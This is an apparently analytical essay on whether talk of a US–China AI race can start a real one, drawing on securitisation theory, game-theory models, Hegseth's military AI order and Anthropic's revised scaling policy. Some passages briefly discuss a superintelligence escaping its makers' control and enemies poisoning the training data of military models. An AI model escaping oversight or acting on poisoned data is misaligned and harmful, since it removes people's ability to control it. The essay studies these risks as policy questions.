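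The China argument probably did not cause Trump's refusal. He had opposed new rules since returning to office, the AI boom had become central to the American economy, and he believed he already had enough power over the companies. He said that all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT" (CBS News, *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*, 2026). Congress was already divided and inactive on AI (Garekar, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, 2026), so the China argument did not stop it from acting either.

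Race rhetoric had a more definite effect on Amodei's proposal, which would let democracies slow down only as far as the American lead allowed. Someone concerned only with safety would have based the limit on how long the safety work would take. If that work takes two years and the lead is six months, the slowdown in Amodei's plan would end before the work was finished, unless China slowed down too. But he may have been responding to a real rival rather than to rhetoric.

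### From the midterms to December

By late November the companies had begun to act. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law that would require risk assessments, audits and outside evaluators, and limit how fast AI could improve itself. He repeated that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He also announced that Anthropic would delay the first stage of training a new model by at least six weeks. He judged the delay against American competitors rather than Chinese ones, calling it "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

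*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by thezvi, points out that Amodei opposes broad federal preemption of state laws. So the head of one of the largest AI companies, who believes China must not win, was now asking for rules that the White House had resisted in the name of beating China.

The November midterms had meanwhile strengthened the case for regulation. Democrats won both houses of Congress, and more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that Trahan may advance her revised FRONTIER Act without Obernolte, with new audit and disclosure requirements for AI that helps to build its successors. A new bipartisan House caucus on AI safety wants to curb the dangers "without sacrificing American leadership".

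The race argument has also helped tighten some rules. Members of both parties want the annual defence bill to include stricter controls on chip exports, and Amodei supports three of the proposals. On 20 November Trump threatened "tremendous penalties" for American companies that build data centres abroad, "because China will take all of them", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump says he’ll penalize U.S. companies that build data centers* (2026). Trump had called safety rules a gift to China, but he was ready to restrict the same companies when he thought doing so would hurt China.

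Amodei's proposed waiting period of 60 to 90 days would be harder to defend in the new Congress than any of the state laws, because its supporters could not argue that it takes almost no time, as they can about a safety plan or an incident report.

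## How does race rhetoric justify secrecy and haste?

Senators could reject the moratorium on state AI laws because it came up for public debate and a vote. Decisions to classify research or rush a weapon into service seldom do, and officials usually justify them by citing a foreign threat.

### How a threat becomes an emergency

Securitisation means presenting an issue as a threat to survival so that an audience accepts measures outside normal politics. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory in a 1998 book. *Against Aschenbrenner*, an essay on the EA Forum, describes how a speaker with some authority declares that something valuable, usually the state, may not survive. If the relevant audience accepts this claim, measures it would normally reject, such as detention without trial, become legitimate.

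In the essay's example, country A builds a coal plant near its border, and the pollution kills ten people a year in country B. Nobody expects B to bomb the plant. But if A fires a missile that kills five people, B bombing the launch site becomes a real possibility. The example shows that the number of deaths alone doesn't decide what counts as a security matter, though it leaves out intent, which is a good reason to treat a missile differently from a coal plant.

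The theory does not tell us whether a threat is real. Someone can securitise an invading army as well as an imaginary one.

In the case of AI, the best-known speaker is Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. His book-length essay *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024, predicted AGI as soon as 2027. Kannegieter (2024) quotes his claim that "the free world's very survival" was at stake. According to *Against Aschenbrenner*, he mentions "national security" 31 times and "humanity" 6 times, and three of his seven uses of "existential" describe a race with China.

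Part of Aschenbrenner's audience agreed with him or had reached the same view independently. Five months later, a congressional commission recommended a "Manhattan Project" for AGI. But most of the exceptional measures he expected did not follow. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, finds Aschenbrenner's computing and energy forecasts more convincing than his political ones, and notes that commercial deals and looser export controls ran counter to the security response he predicted. The sale of H200 chips to China suggests that the government had not fully accepted the threat.

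The moratorium failed at a different step, because senators who accepted the threat still rejected the remedy. An audience has to accept both.

Speakers can also present a danger as a threat to everyone. *Against Aschenbrenner* draws on a 2023 study by Nathan Sears of ten attempts to do this, on subjects from atomic energy to biodiversity loss. Sears found that the attempts tended to fail when the great powers came to see the issue as one of national survival. Those on the ozone hole and biological weapons at least partly succeeded. The AI executives who asked for a slowdown in September 2026 presented AI itself as the danger, and Trump replied by talking about China, which fits the pattern. But with only ten cases, it is hard to tell whether the national framing prevented cooperation or whether governments that had already decided against cooperating found it convenient.

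### Aschenbrenner's plan to lock down the laboratories

In *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner argued that AI companies have two things worth stealing. One is a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief who copied the file containing them would have the finished model without paying for the research or the chips. The other is the technical ideas behind the next generation of models. He thought keeping those ideas from China could easily be worth as much as having 10 to 100 times the computing power.

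He did not believe companies could protect either. Google DeepMind, which he thought might have the best security, admitted it was at level 0 on its own scale, where level 4 would give it some chance against the most capable states. He also cited an unnamed security expert who estimated that even after a crash programme by the companies, China could probably still steal the weights of an AGI if it made this its top priority. Getting the probability below 10% would more or less require a government project.

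Researchers in such a project would work in rooms built for classified material, and its data centres would be cut off from outside networks. The researchers would undergo extreme vetting and constant monitoring, and have "substantially reduced freedoms to leave". Aschenbrenner counted the power to threaten leakers with prison among the government's advantages.

His argument was partly about safety. He wrote that a lead of one or two years would give American developers a reasonable margin to make superintelligence safe, but a lead of one or two months would give them none. If a rival stole the weights, the careful developer would lose the time it had meant to spend on precautions.

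Aschenbrenner wrote that the Chinese Communist Party "probably isn't fully AGI-pilled yet", and called this the "saving grace" for American security. His case depends on the all-out effort China would make once the Party changed its mind. That prospect is a legitimate reason to prepare, since secure data centres take years to build, but much of the chapter reads as if the race were already under way.

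He also predicted that American laboratories would leak key AGI breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months, or by mid-2026. Outsiders can hardly check this, because Chinese models stayed a few months behind American ones, and that might happen whether Chinese companies stole the ideas, distilled them from American models or worked them out for themselves.

### What secrecy hides

Garrison Lovely could check the commission's case for a "Manhattan Project" because its report was public. Sam Altman warned intelligence officials about a similar Chinese project in 2017, but outsiders could not question the warning because they did not know about it.

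A mistake in an assessment of China is more likely to be spotted when more analysts can read it. If ten analysts each have a 20% chance of spotting the mistake, the chance that at least one does is 89%. If only two have clearance to read the assessment, the chance falls to 36%. These figures assume that the analysts think independently. People with clearance often rely on the same briefings, so the chance for the smaller group may be even lower.

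Expert advisers may not correct such mistakes. *Against Aschenbrenner* gives the example of the physicist Edward Teller, who helped persuade the US government of false claims about Soviet capabilities during the "Star Wars" debates over missile defence.

Secrecy inside AI companies would also hide evidence about the companies themselves. Much of what the public knows about the race between OpenAI and Anthropic comes from insiders such as Jacob Coxon, who wrote about it after resigning. In a laboratory run as Aschenbrenner proposes, a researcher might fear prosecution for a similar post. Khlaaf and West (2025) point out in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that military use makes independent scrutiny even harder, because companies keep their models secret and armed forces classify how they use them.

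A company can protect a model's weights and still publish its safety tests. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) calls for something similar. The company publishes regular risk reports with sensitive details removed, and for its most capable models it may have to show outside reviewers a nearly complete version. The reviewers say publicly whether the removed details affect the conclusions. Intelligence about a foreign rival is harder to handle this way because publishing the evidence can expose the source.

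### Real theft and its cost to scientists

Some secrecy is warranted whether or not there is a race. Aschenbrenner cites the arrest of a Chinese national for stealing AI code from Google. Criminals, terrorists or North Korea could also misuse stolen model weights. War on the Rocks (2025) argues for starting early because companies need years to build secure data centres and supply chains, while AI models improve within months.

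This argument is strongest for model weights, because a company can lock up a file without restricting what its researchers say about risk. It is weaker for ideas. Even when a company says little about its ideas, competitors can work them out, as DeepSeek did after OpenAI released o1. Keeping ideas secret also requires control over the people who know them, which has drawbacks that locking up a file does not.

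The China Initiative, which the US Justice Department launched in 2018 to combat economic espionage, provides evidence of those harms. The department investigated many university scientists before ending the programme in 2022. For *Caught in the Crossfire*, Xie, Lin and colleagues (2023) surveyed 1,304 faculty members of Chinese origin at American universities. They found that 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers, 42% were afraid to conduct research, and 61% had thought about leaving the United States.

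The survey covered many fields, so it is not evidence about AI laboratories in particular. Worried scientists may have been more likely to respond, and many blamed anti-Asian violence as well as government investigations. Respondents who had thought about leaving may also never do so. Even so, a security campaign that frightens researchers could drive some of them to the rival it is meant to hold back. Aschenbrenner's vetting would apply to far fewer people, but they would be the ones a Chinese company would most like to hire.

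### "As if we were at war"

Security also takes time. Aschenbrenner thought that a 10% slowdown would be worth accepting to keep secrets, but that no company would slow down alone for fear of its competitors. Someone who believes in the race therefore has to decide how much speed to give up for security, and the US military has put speed first.

On 9 January 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, issued the *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026) of the Department of War, the Trump administration's new name for the Department of Defense. In the order, he declared that "speed wins" and ranked the risks of moving too slowly above those of "imperfect alignment".

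Hegseth did not define "imperfect alignment." Most readers will take it to mean AI systems that do not reliably do what their makers intend, but elsewhere in the order he used "aligned" and "aligns" for policies that agree with each other. He may have meant, at least in part, that offices should act before they all agree.

The rest of the order calls for haste more clearly. Hegseth wanted the latest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release, and made this a primary criterion for buying them. He listed testing, evaluation and certification among the possible "blockers" to eliminate, and told officials to approach trade-offs between risks "as if we were at war". A new board would meet monthly and could waive any requirement not in a statute. Managers would report how quickly they deployed AI, how much people used it and how it affected missions, but the public text does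 not require them to count errors or accidents.

According to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth said in a speech that barriers in testing and evaluation were now "operational risks". A slow test can be a risk if soldiers need the equipment, but the test is also how the army finds out whether the equipment will endanger them.

Hegseth's order is the clearest case of successful securitisation in AI policy. Aschenbrenner had to persuade a government, whereas Hegseth's immediate audience was his subordinates, whose job was to carry out the order. He could not override laws passed by Congress, but he could change how his department weighed risks without outside agreement.

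He gave no public evidence for the comparison of risks. The order does not mention China or any other rival, and it describes the United States as already ahead. Classified annexes cover some special projects. These annexes or other secret assessments may contain better evidence. If so, outsiders cannot check it, and secrecy has made the case for haste harder to challenge.

Some of the haste is reasonable. Large bureaucracies do delay useful software for bad reasons, and Hegseth might have wanted to fix this even without talk of a race. One of his seven main projects gives three million military and civilian staff access to commercial AI models. If a model makes a mistake in a routine memo, somebody can correct it. Another project, Agent Network, develops AI agents for decisions "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", where a mistake could kill the wrong people. The order puts speed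 first in both projects. The race language is most harmful here, because it justifies the same haste for both despite their very different stakes.

### How haste could weaken defence

Khlaaf and West warned about this kind of reasoning nine months before Hegseth's order. They argued that claims of an AI arms race were leading the United States to accept military systems that failed ordinary safety standards, and that this would harm the security it was supposed to protect.

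The argument starts with risk thresholds, the levels of risk above which somebody has to act. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the Manhattan Project, helped develop this approach for nuclear power during the Cold War. He proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, comparable to the risks of everyday life, with a much stricter target for designers. Starr thought that in a democracy, experts should estimate the risk and society should decide how much to accept.

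Khlaaf and West say that AI developers have taken over both jobs. Some companies promise that their models will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe", without saying what that means or what probability they would accept. Safety engineers, by contrast, set numerical limits on failure. On one common scale, a protective system may fail at most once in every 10,000 times it is needed at the strictest level, and at most once in every ten at the loosest.

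Security could suffer in several ways. Commercial models learn from data that an enemy can tamper with, and if an army uses one model in many systems, an enemy can exploit the same weakness in all of them. Errors can also accumulate when one system feeds another. If three systems in a row are each right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent, all three will be right only 73% of the time. Khlaaf and West describe an Israeli method of estimating how many civilians were in an area from mobile phone data. It missed children without phones and anyone whose battery had run out, so any decision based on it relied on an inaccurate count.

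A country afraid of falling behind fields unreliable systems, its rivals exploit them, and it ends up at the disadvantage it feared. This has been called a self-fulfilling prophecy. It could happen even if no rival had been racing, since a spy can exploit a weak system whatever his own country's plans for AI.

The paper is better at explaining the danger than at showing that it has happened, since it identifies no American military defeat or breach that followed from lowering a threshold to keep up with China. The comparison with Starr's limits is also imperfect, because they were for power stations. A fairer comparison would be with Cold War weapons, whose makers may have tolerated more risk. Some of the doubts it raises about AI models' competence may be out of date, because the models have improved greatly since April 2025, but a more capable model can still have been trained on poisoned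 data.

Starr's example does support the narrower conclusion that a race does not by itself force a country to abandon safety standards. American engineers worked out strict limits for nuclear reactors during a real arms race.

### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

Anthropic made a similar choice between caution and speed. Since 2023 it had promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable, which implied that it would pause if the safeguards were not ready. It removed that promise in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026.

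The old promise was weaker than many people thought. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that it always had an escape clause. At first the clause covered only an extreme emergency, but from the second version on, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach a dangerous level of capability without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund had already doubted that the company would ever pause.

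The new version kept existing protections. Under it, Anthropic would still delay a highly capable model if it had a significant lead, or if all its competitors at that level had strong safeguards and its own were worse. Anthropic issued three more versions by the end of May, so these terms may have changed.

Anthropic's main explanation was a "collective action problem". If a careful developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic admitted that this situation "has not yet arisen". It was responding to what its competitors might do, like a state racing against a rival that may not be racing. Anthropic had better grounds for its fear than such a state, because its competitors were openly building the same technology.

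Other statements also point to commercial competition. An Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Firstpost reports that Anthropic cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, emphasised a different reason. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he wrote that the change was mainly meant to fix design flaws. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a dangerous threshold could have forced Anthropic to pause, so staff felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that it had not. He also thought models might cross the next thresholds within two years, and that the company could not protect them from the most capable states by then without pausing, perhaps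 for years. RAND had described its highest security level as "currently not possible".

Karnofsky has an interest in presenting the change as an improvement rather than a retreat. But his explanation is consistent with competitive pressure, because a pause of several years would have been much less damaging without rivals. He wrote that some companies close behind the leaders would see a unilateral pause "as an opportunity rather than a warning".

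Talk of a race with China probably had little direct influence on Anthropic's new policy. The post announcing it (Anthropic, 2026) did not mention China. Even if nobody had called AI development a race, the company would still have competed with OpenAI and Google, and its old policy would have had the same flaws.

An indirect influence is more plausible. Anthropic complained of an "anti-regulatory political climate" in which the government had put competitiveness ahead of safety. Binding rules on every American developer would have reduced the advantage a careless competitor could gain from Anthropic's caution, but politicians resisted such rules, and one of the reasons they gave was competition with China.

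If competition was the main reason for dropping the pledge, Anthropic should be more willing to slow down when it expects its competitors to do the same. What it did later roughly fits this, since it announced its November training delay after rival executives backed Amodei's call for a slower pace. But the attack on Hugging Face had also happened by then, so Anthropic may have slowed down because it had become more afraid of the technology, regardless of its competitors.

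## How could talk start a race that nobody was running?

Talk of a race can lead a country to weaken its rules or rush its army even if no rival hears it. But it can start a race only if it changes what both sides do. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh thought it could, and the idea behind their claim is much older than AI.

### The run on the Last National Bank

The sociologist W. I. Thomas wrote, "If men define situations as real, they are real in their consequences." Merton (1948), in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, called this the Thomas theorem and illustrated it with an invented bank.

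In 1932, the Last National Bank is sound. One Wednesday its president, Cartwright Millingville, notices factory workers queuing at the counters, although payday is not until Saturday. A rumour has spread that the bank is insolvent. No bank can repay everybody at once, so each withdrawal gives the remaining depositors a better reason to take their money out, and by the end of Thursday the bank really is insolvent.

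Merton called this a self-fulfilling prophecy, a belief that is false at first but leads people to act in ways that make it true. It happens only in human affairs, since predictions about Halley's comet do not change its orbit. In another of his examples, which is close to the AI case, two nations believe that war is inevitable. Each answers the other's "offensive" moves with "defensive" ones, and their stockpiles grow until the expectation of war helps to cause one. People who predicted the war can then cite it as proof that they were right.

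A prediction can also prevent what it predicts. A warning about an AI race might frighten two governments into a treaty, and the warning would then have had a large effect without coming true.

In *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, Biggs (2011) proposed two tests for whether a belief counts as one. First, a different belief would have to have produced a different outcome. Second, at least some of the people involved must fail to see this and think their belief simply reflected the facts. Driving on the left fails the second test, since British drivers know they do it only because everybody else does. Likewise, two governments that each knew the other was racing only in response would be stuck in the race, but it would not be a self-fulfilling prophecy in this sense.

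Biggs also reports evidence that weakens Merton's story. Runs forced some sound American banks to suspend withdrawals, but there is little evidence that runs often destroyed such banks. In the Chicago panic of 1932, where Merton's story is set, the banks that failed already differed in important ways from those that survived. Solvent banks could survive because large depositors, who knew more about their finances, kept confidence in them. Governments are more like large depositors than factory workers. They have intelligence agencies and can look at a rival's budgets and chip orders, so a rumour should not move them as easily.

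### What the AI version assumes

Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, applied the idea to AI. American companies aim their warnings at Washington, but Chinese leaders are an audience too. The more the West describes AI as winner-takes-all, the more pressure China is under to speed up, and the more China speeds up, the more justified Western governments feel. This argument has four premises, all open to objection:

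- *The rival hears the talk.* This is the safest premise, because the speeches are public and Chinese state media report on them. But a phrase can change in translation, as one of Chen Yixin's did on its way into English.
- *The rival takes the talk as evidence of what the speaker's country intends.* It might take it as salesmanship instead. In 2025 a Chinese analyst could read that America had to win the AI race, and also that the White House planned to let Nvidia sell chips to China.
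- *The rival does better by racing if it expects a race.* A country that can catch up cheaply may prefer to follow. One that cannot catch up may try to stop the leader, and Werner worries that China might disrupt chip production or even seize Taiwan. That would be a disaster, but not a race.
- *The rival responds visibly, and its response seems to confirm the original claim.* Some of the response may be secret, and the rest may be ambiguous, since a new chip factory is as consistent with ordinary industrial policy as with a race.

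The argument works only if all four premises hold. If each had a 70% chance of holding given the ones before it, there would be about a 24% chance that all four held. But race talk goes on for years, and a claim that doesn't alarm foreign officials one year may alarm them the next.

### A game in which talk can decide the outcome

Game theory can make the premise about racing more precise. Suppose two states each decide whether to race or hold back, without knowing what the other will do. The table gives invented payoffs for one state, and the other's are the same.

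| | The other holds back | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

This is a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt. Both states prefer mutual restraint, but the worst outcome for either is to hold back while the other races, so each will race if it expects the other to.

Suppose one state believes there is a probability *p* that the other will race. On average, holding back is worth 4(1 − *p*) to it, and racing is worth 3(1 − *p*) + 2*p*, or 3 − *p*. Racing is the better choice when *p* is above 1/3.

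If *p* is 0.2, holding back is worth 3.2 and racing 2.8, so the state holds back. If a series of speeches raises *p* to 0.4, holding back is worth 2.4 and racing 2.6, so the state races, even though neither state's technology or aims have changed. The other state now has a good reason to race too, and each ends up with 2 instead of the 4 it would have had if both had held back.

The tipping point depends on which mistake is worse. A state loses 1 point by racing against a rival that would have held back (3 instead of 4), but 2 points by holding back against a rival that races (0 instead of 2). Biggs gives this kind of imbalance as one reason people act on false beliefs, especially when waiting for better evidence is risky. A depositor loses very little by taking money out of a sound bank, but may lose everything by leaving it in a failing one.

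Now suppose that racing alone is worth 5 instead of 3. Even a state that is certain its rival will hold back does better by racing (5 instead of 4), and racing is also better if the rival races (2 instead of 0). This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both states race and get 2 each, even if nobody has ever mentioned a race.

So whether talk can start an AI race depends on whether AI is more like the trust dilemma or the prisoner's dilemma.

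### The argument that superintelligence is a trust dilemma

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) accept the assumptions of people who want to race and argue that those assumptions are reasons not to. They suppose that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states know this and care most about survival.

If superintelligence could defeat a nuclear deterrent, racing to build it could start a war. A rival would have reason to attack the data centres before the project was finished, perhaps with a cyberattack or a limited strike that it hoped would not escalate.

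Racing would also make it easier to lose control of the technology. A system that could overpower every army would threaten its own makers if it escaped their control. It would give them that military advantage only if its abilities grew extremely fast, which would leave them less time to learn how to control it.

Even if the United States built a superintelligence it could control, the few people in charge of it could dominate their own country as well as foreign ones, so winning the race might end the democracy that winning was supposed to protect.

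If these dangers are serious, a state that trusts its rival to hold back will prefer to do the same. Katzke and Futerman conclude that states need a way to check on each other. Arms control often fails because inspections thorough enough to expose cheating can also expose military secrets. But they expect a superintelligence project to be fairly easy to inspect, since it would need enormous data centres unlike those used for most civilian AI, and no economy would depend on it yet. They concede that the project would be harder to detect if developers learned to train such a system across many smaller sites.

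The paper gives two numerical examples with very different implications for race rhetoric. In one, a state gets 10 if both sides hold back, 1 if both race, 2 if it races alone and 0 if it holds back alone (reading the table in the order that fits the text). Racing is then the better choice only if the state thinks the chance of its rival racing is above 8/9, and few speeches could persuade it of that.

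In the other example, the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence it builds, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States does not. It considers these outcomes equally bad, so it builds. It would do the same for any estimate of the Chinese risk above 10%. If American officials had put that risk at 5%, they would have held back, so a few alarming reports could be enough to change their decision.

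### The case against

An advocate of racing can reply that a careful leader would probably keep control of its AI. Winning alone might then be worth more than mutual restraint, which would make the game a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman can fairly question whether a system able to defeat every army would be easy to control. But governments act on the risks they believe in, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that policymakers may underestimate the danger of rogue AI because they see superintelligence as science fiction. Officials who believed in the prize but not the danger would race regardless of what they expected their rival to do.

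*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) shows how the game between two states changes with the payoffs. In its model, each state either pauses or races, and a state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of losing control. *C* is the harm from losing control, on a scale where winning safely is worth 1. *W* is the winner's advantage, which ranges from 0, where the loser is as well off as the winner, to 1, where the winner takes everything.

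Suppose the two states are evenly matched, the winner takes everything, and there is little uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. An outcome is stable if neither state could do better by changing its choice alone. Under the model's formulas, racing is the only stable outcome if *C* is below about 1.6. Between about 1.6 and 8.9, the states face a trust dilemma, in which a mutual pause and a mutual race are both stable. Above that, each state pauses whatever the other does.

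Trust also stops mattering if the contest is lopsided. Suppose the leader would have an 88% chance of winning if both states made the same choice. The formulas then give a single stable outcome for every value of *C*, so reassurance and alarm make no difference. The rhetoric is therefore most dangerous in a close contest, where Roussel and colleagues also find the strongest temptation to cut corners. Nobody knows how close a contest between the United States and China would be.

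In the model, talk could also start a race by exaggerating the prize. Suppose two evenly matched states put *C* at 1.2 and *W* at 0.7. They are in a trust dilemma, and a mutual pause could last. If their leaders come to believe that the winner takes everything, *W* rises to 1 and racing becomes the only stable outcome, even though neither government has changed its mind about the other's plans. A slogan such as "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" could therefore do harm even if it doesn't change anyone's opinion of China.

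Warnings about losing control have the opposite effect, because they raise *C*. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments have taken this danger more seriously since 2023, and that a pause may be closer to states' self-interest than people assume. Some of their evidence is out of date, such as the Biden executive order that Trump revoked in 2025. Their paper is a preprint, and two of its co-authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to ban superintelligence until it is safe. In the model, each state is also a single decision-maker that chooses once, but real governments could change course after seeing what a rival does.

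A large prize can produce a race even when teams have no beliefs about their rivals. *Modelling and Influencing the AI Bidding War* (Han, Pereira and Lenaerts, 2019) uses evolutionary game theory, in which successful strategies spread through a population. In each round, development teams choose between safe and unsafe work, and safe work is slower and costs more. Some teams always work safely, some never do, and some do only under certain conditions. In preliminary results for two-team races, the teams that always work unsafely take over when the benefit of winning is large.

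This describes AI companies, which can copy each other's successful habits, better than it describes two superpowers. It suggests the race among American companies could have begun without anyone calling it a race.

### How cautious states can frighten each other

States can end up racing without wanting victory. The political scientist Robert Jervis analysed the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make others feel less safe and lead them to respond in kind. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) attributes the dilemma to the lack of much practical difference between offensive and defensive weapons. Jervis modelled the dilemma as a stag hunt and thought that states kept arming partly because they did not understand it.

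AI makes intentions especially hard to read because a data centre built for medical research could also support cyberattacks. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. So an official who hears an exaggerated claim about a rival's AI cannot easily disprove it.

Baliga and Sjöström showed that states could fall into an arms race even if they understood how mutual fear could cause one. In their model, each government is unsure how aggressive its rival is. Suppose 5% of possible rivals would race whatever happened. Another 10% are less aggressive, but would race if they saw a 5% chance of facing a racer. That chance exists, so they race too, which brings the total to 15%. Governments that would race at a 15% chance then join them, and the fear may go on spreading until almost every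 government races.

These percentages are invented, and the process can stop. If the next most nervous governments would race only when they saw a 30% chance that a rival was racing, the process stops at 15%. But Baliga and Sjöström proved that under some conditions an arms race is certain even if truly aggressive governments are extremely rare. Race rhetoric could set this off by making such governments seem a little more common than they are.

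### When do governments believe costless talk?

Economists call a message "cheap talk" if the sender loses nothing by sending it and isn't bound by it. Suppose Chinese officials think there is a 20% chance that the American government is racing to AGI. Its speeches would raise that to 40% only if the officials thought a racing government was almost three times as likely to make them as one that wasn't racing.

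American politicians have other reasons to talk about a race, such as winning votes or defending a bill. If they would make these speeches 90% of the time when racing and 80% of the time when not, hearing one should raise the estimate only from 20% to 22%. Foreign officials who understand Washington should therefore learn little from its slogans. (Frightened officials may not reason so calmly.)

Promises of restraint are hard to believe for a different reason. In the trust dilemma above, a state gains if its rival holds back, whether or not it plans to race, so even a state that means to race has a reason to promise that it won't. Baliga and Sjöström cite the game theorist Robert Aumann, who argued that communication is particularly difficult in a stag hunt.

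Baliga and Sjöström found that cheap talk could sometimes cut the chance of an arms race from certainty to almost zero, if truly aggressive states were rare. They describe three kinds of state. A very tough one always arms, a normal one arms only if it is almost sure its rival will, and a fairly tough one wants to do whatever its rival does. The very tough and normal states send peaceful messages to discourage the other side from arming. The fairly tough state sends a hostile message because it most wants to know what its rival will do, and sending that message makes the rival's choice certain.

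In this model, hostile talk does not come from the states most determined to arm, so a government that hears race rhetoric should not assume the worst about the speaker. Baliga and Sjöström add that communication would not help in a prisoner's dilemma.

Much race talk comes from companies and commentators, who don't decide what governments do. In *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict*, Baliga and Sjöström studied how someone without that power could provoke a conflict. Their "provocateur" openly wants his own country to be aggressive and knows how its leader really feels, but can only make a public statement.

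A speaker can make both countries more aggressive if each tends to answer aggression with aggression. He speaks only when his country's leader is a moderate who would become aggressive out of fear. The foreign government hears him, expects the leader to become aggressive, and becomes more aggressive itself, which gives the leader something to fear. The speaker's silence is harmful too, because the foreign government concludes that the leader is not that kind of moderate and becomes more suspicious of the leader. But if aggression by one country makes the other back down, the speaker's statements have no effect.

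A technology executive who openly wants a race and has access to the White House resembles this provocateur. But the provocateur has influence only because foreign officials can infer something from when he speaks, and they learn nothing from an executive who gives every president the same warning every year. A sudden change in what well-connected people say is therefore more dangerous than the usual slogans.

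Uncertainty can also reduce the incentive to arm. *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* describes a small country that refuses inspections, so that a larger one cannot tell whether it has weapons of mass destruction. This doubt partly deters an attack, as the weapons would, so the small country has less reason to build them, although it may still be attacked. A government that kept rivals unsure about its AI might similarly feel less need to race.

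Actions are usually better evidence of intent than speeches. Suppose foreign officials think there is a 20% chance that a government is racing. If a racing government has a 60% chance of launching a crash programme and any other government has a 5% chance, officials who see such a programme should raise their estimate to 75%.

### How talk turns into budgets and promises

Talk can also lead to a race through its effects at home. Suppose a minister persuades parliament to fund a programme to beat China to AGI. An agency hires staff, contractors build data centres, and local politicians promise jobs. Then better intelligence shows that China was not racing. By now many people depend on the programme, and to cancel it the minister would have to admit an expensive mistake.

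Suppose the government in the trust dilemma above would lose 2 points at home by cancelling its programme. Mutual restraint is now worth 2 to it instead of 4, and holding back alone is worth −2. Racing is still worth 3 if the rival holds back and 2 if the rival races, so racing is the better choice either way. A government that started its programme because of a false belief would therefore still do better to race after dropping that belief.

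Merton thought people could escape a self-fulfilling prophecy only by giving up the belief that started it. He doubted that education alone would persuade them to, because social forces sustain such beliefs. Elections may be one of those forces. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that politicians competing for office may make short-term choices that harm their country in the long run. Money may be another. Werner argues that AI companies talk about China because little else wins support from both American parties for government resources.

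This domestic route is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Stronger evidence would be a case in which officials accepted that a rival was not racing but kept funding the race anyway. The United States is some evidence against it, because after years of race talk the Trump administration still called imminent AGI a distraction and sold advanced chips to China. Researchers could check whether the budgets of government AI programmes shrank after their original justification collapsed.

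If race rhetoric persuades the United States to fund an AI programme, the programme also makes the threat more believable abroad. Chinese officials can dismiss a speech about winning as salesmanship, but they would find it much harder to dismiss a programme with thousands of staff. Talk meant only for American voters could therefore start a race with China, even if the Chinese government had never taken the talk itself seriously.

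## Has talk of a race ever produced one?

A false belief can start a race only if it leads one country to build up and that build-up leads its rival to do the same. The United States has had two famous false alarms, over a German atomic bomb in the Second World War and over Soviet missiles in the late 1950s. Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl used both in *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022) to argue that governments should examine claims of a race coolly before acting on them.

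Belfield and Ruhl describe the American response in each case as a mistaken sprint, a crash programme to beat a rival who was not racing. Both cases were chosen because the fear was false, so they can't be used to estimate how often such fears are false. Belfield and Ruhl accept that some sprints are justified. A fair test also has to include cases in which the rival's programme was real.

### The missile gap

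In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. In October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. By December American intelligence agencies thought the Soviet Union could have 500 ICBMs in service sometime between mid-1960 and mid-1961, according to the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970). Politicians compared forecasts like this with the smaller number of missiles the United States planned to build, and the difference became known as the missile gap.

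Later forecasts were lower but still much too high. *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 2011) compares an estimate from February 1960 with the number of launchers the Soviet Union turned out to have.

| | Actual launchers | Agencies' joint forecast | Air Force forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

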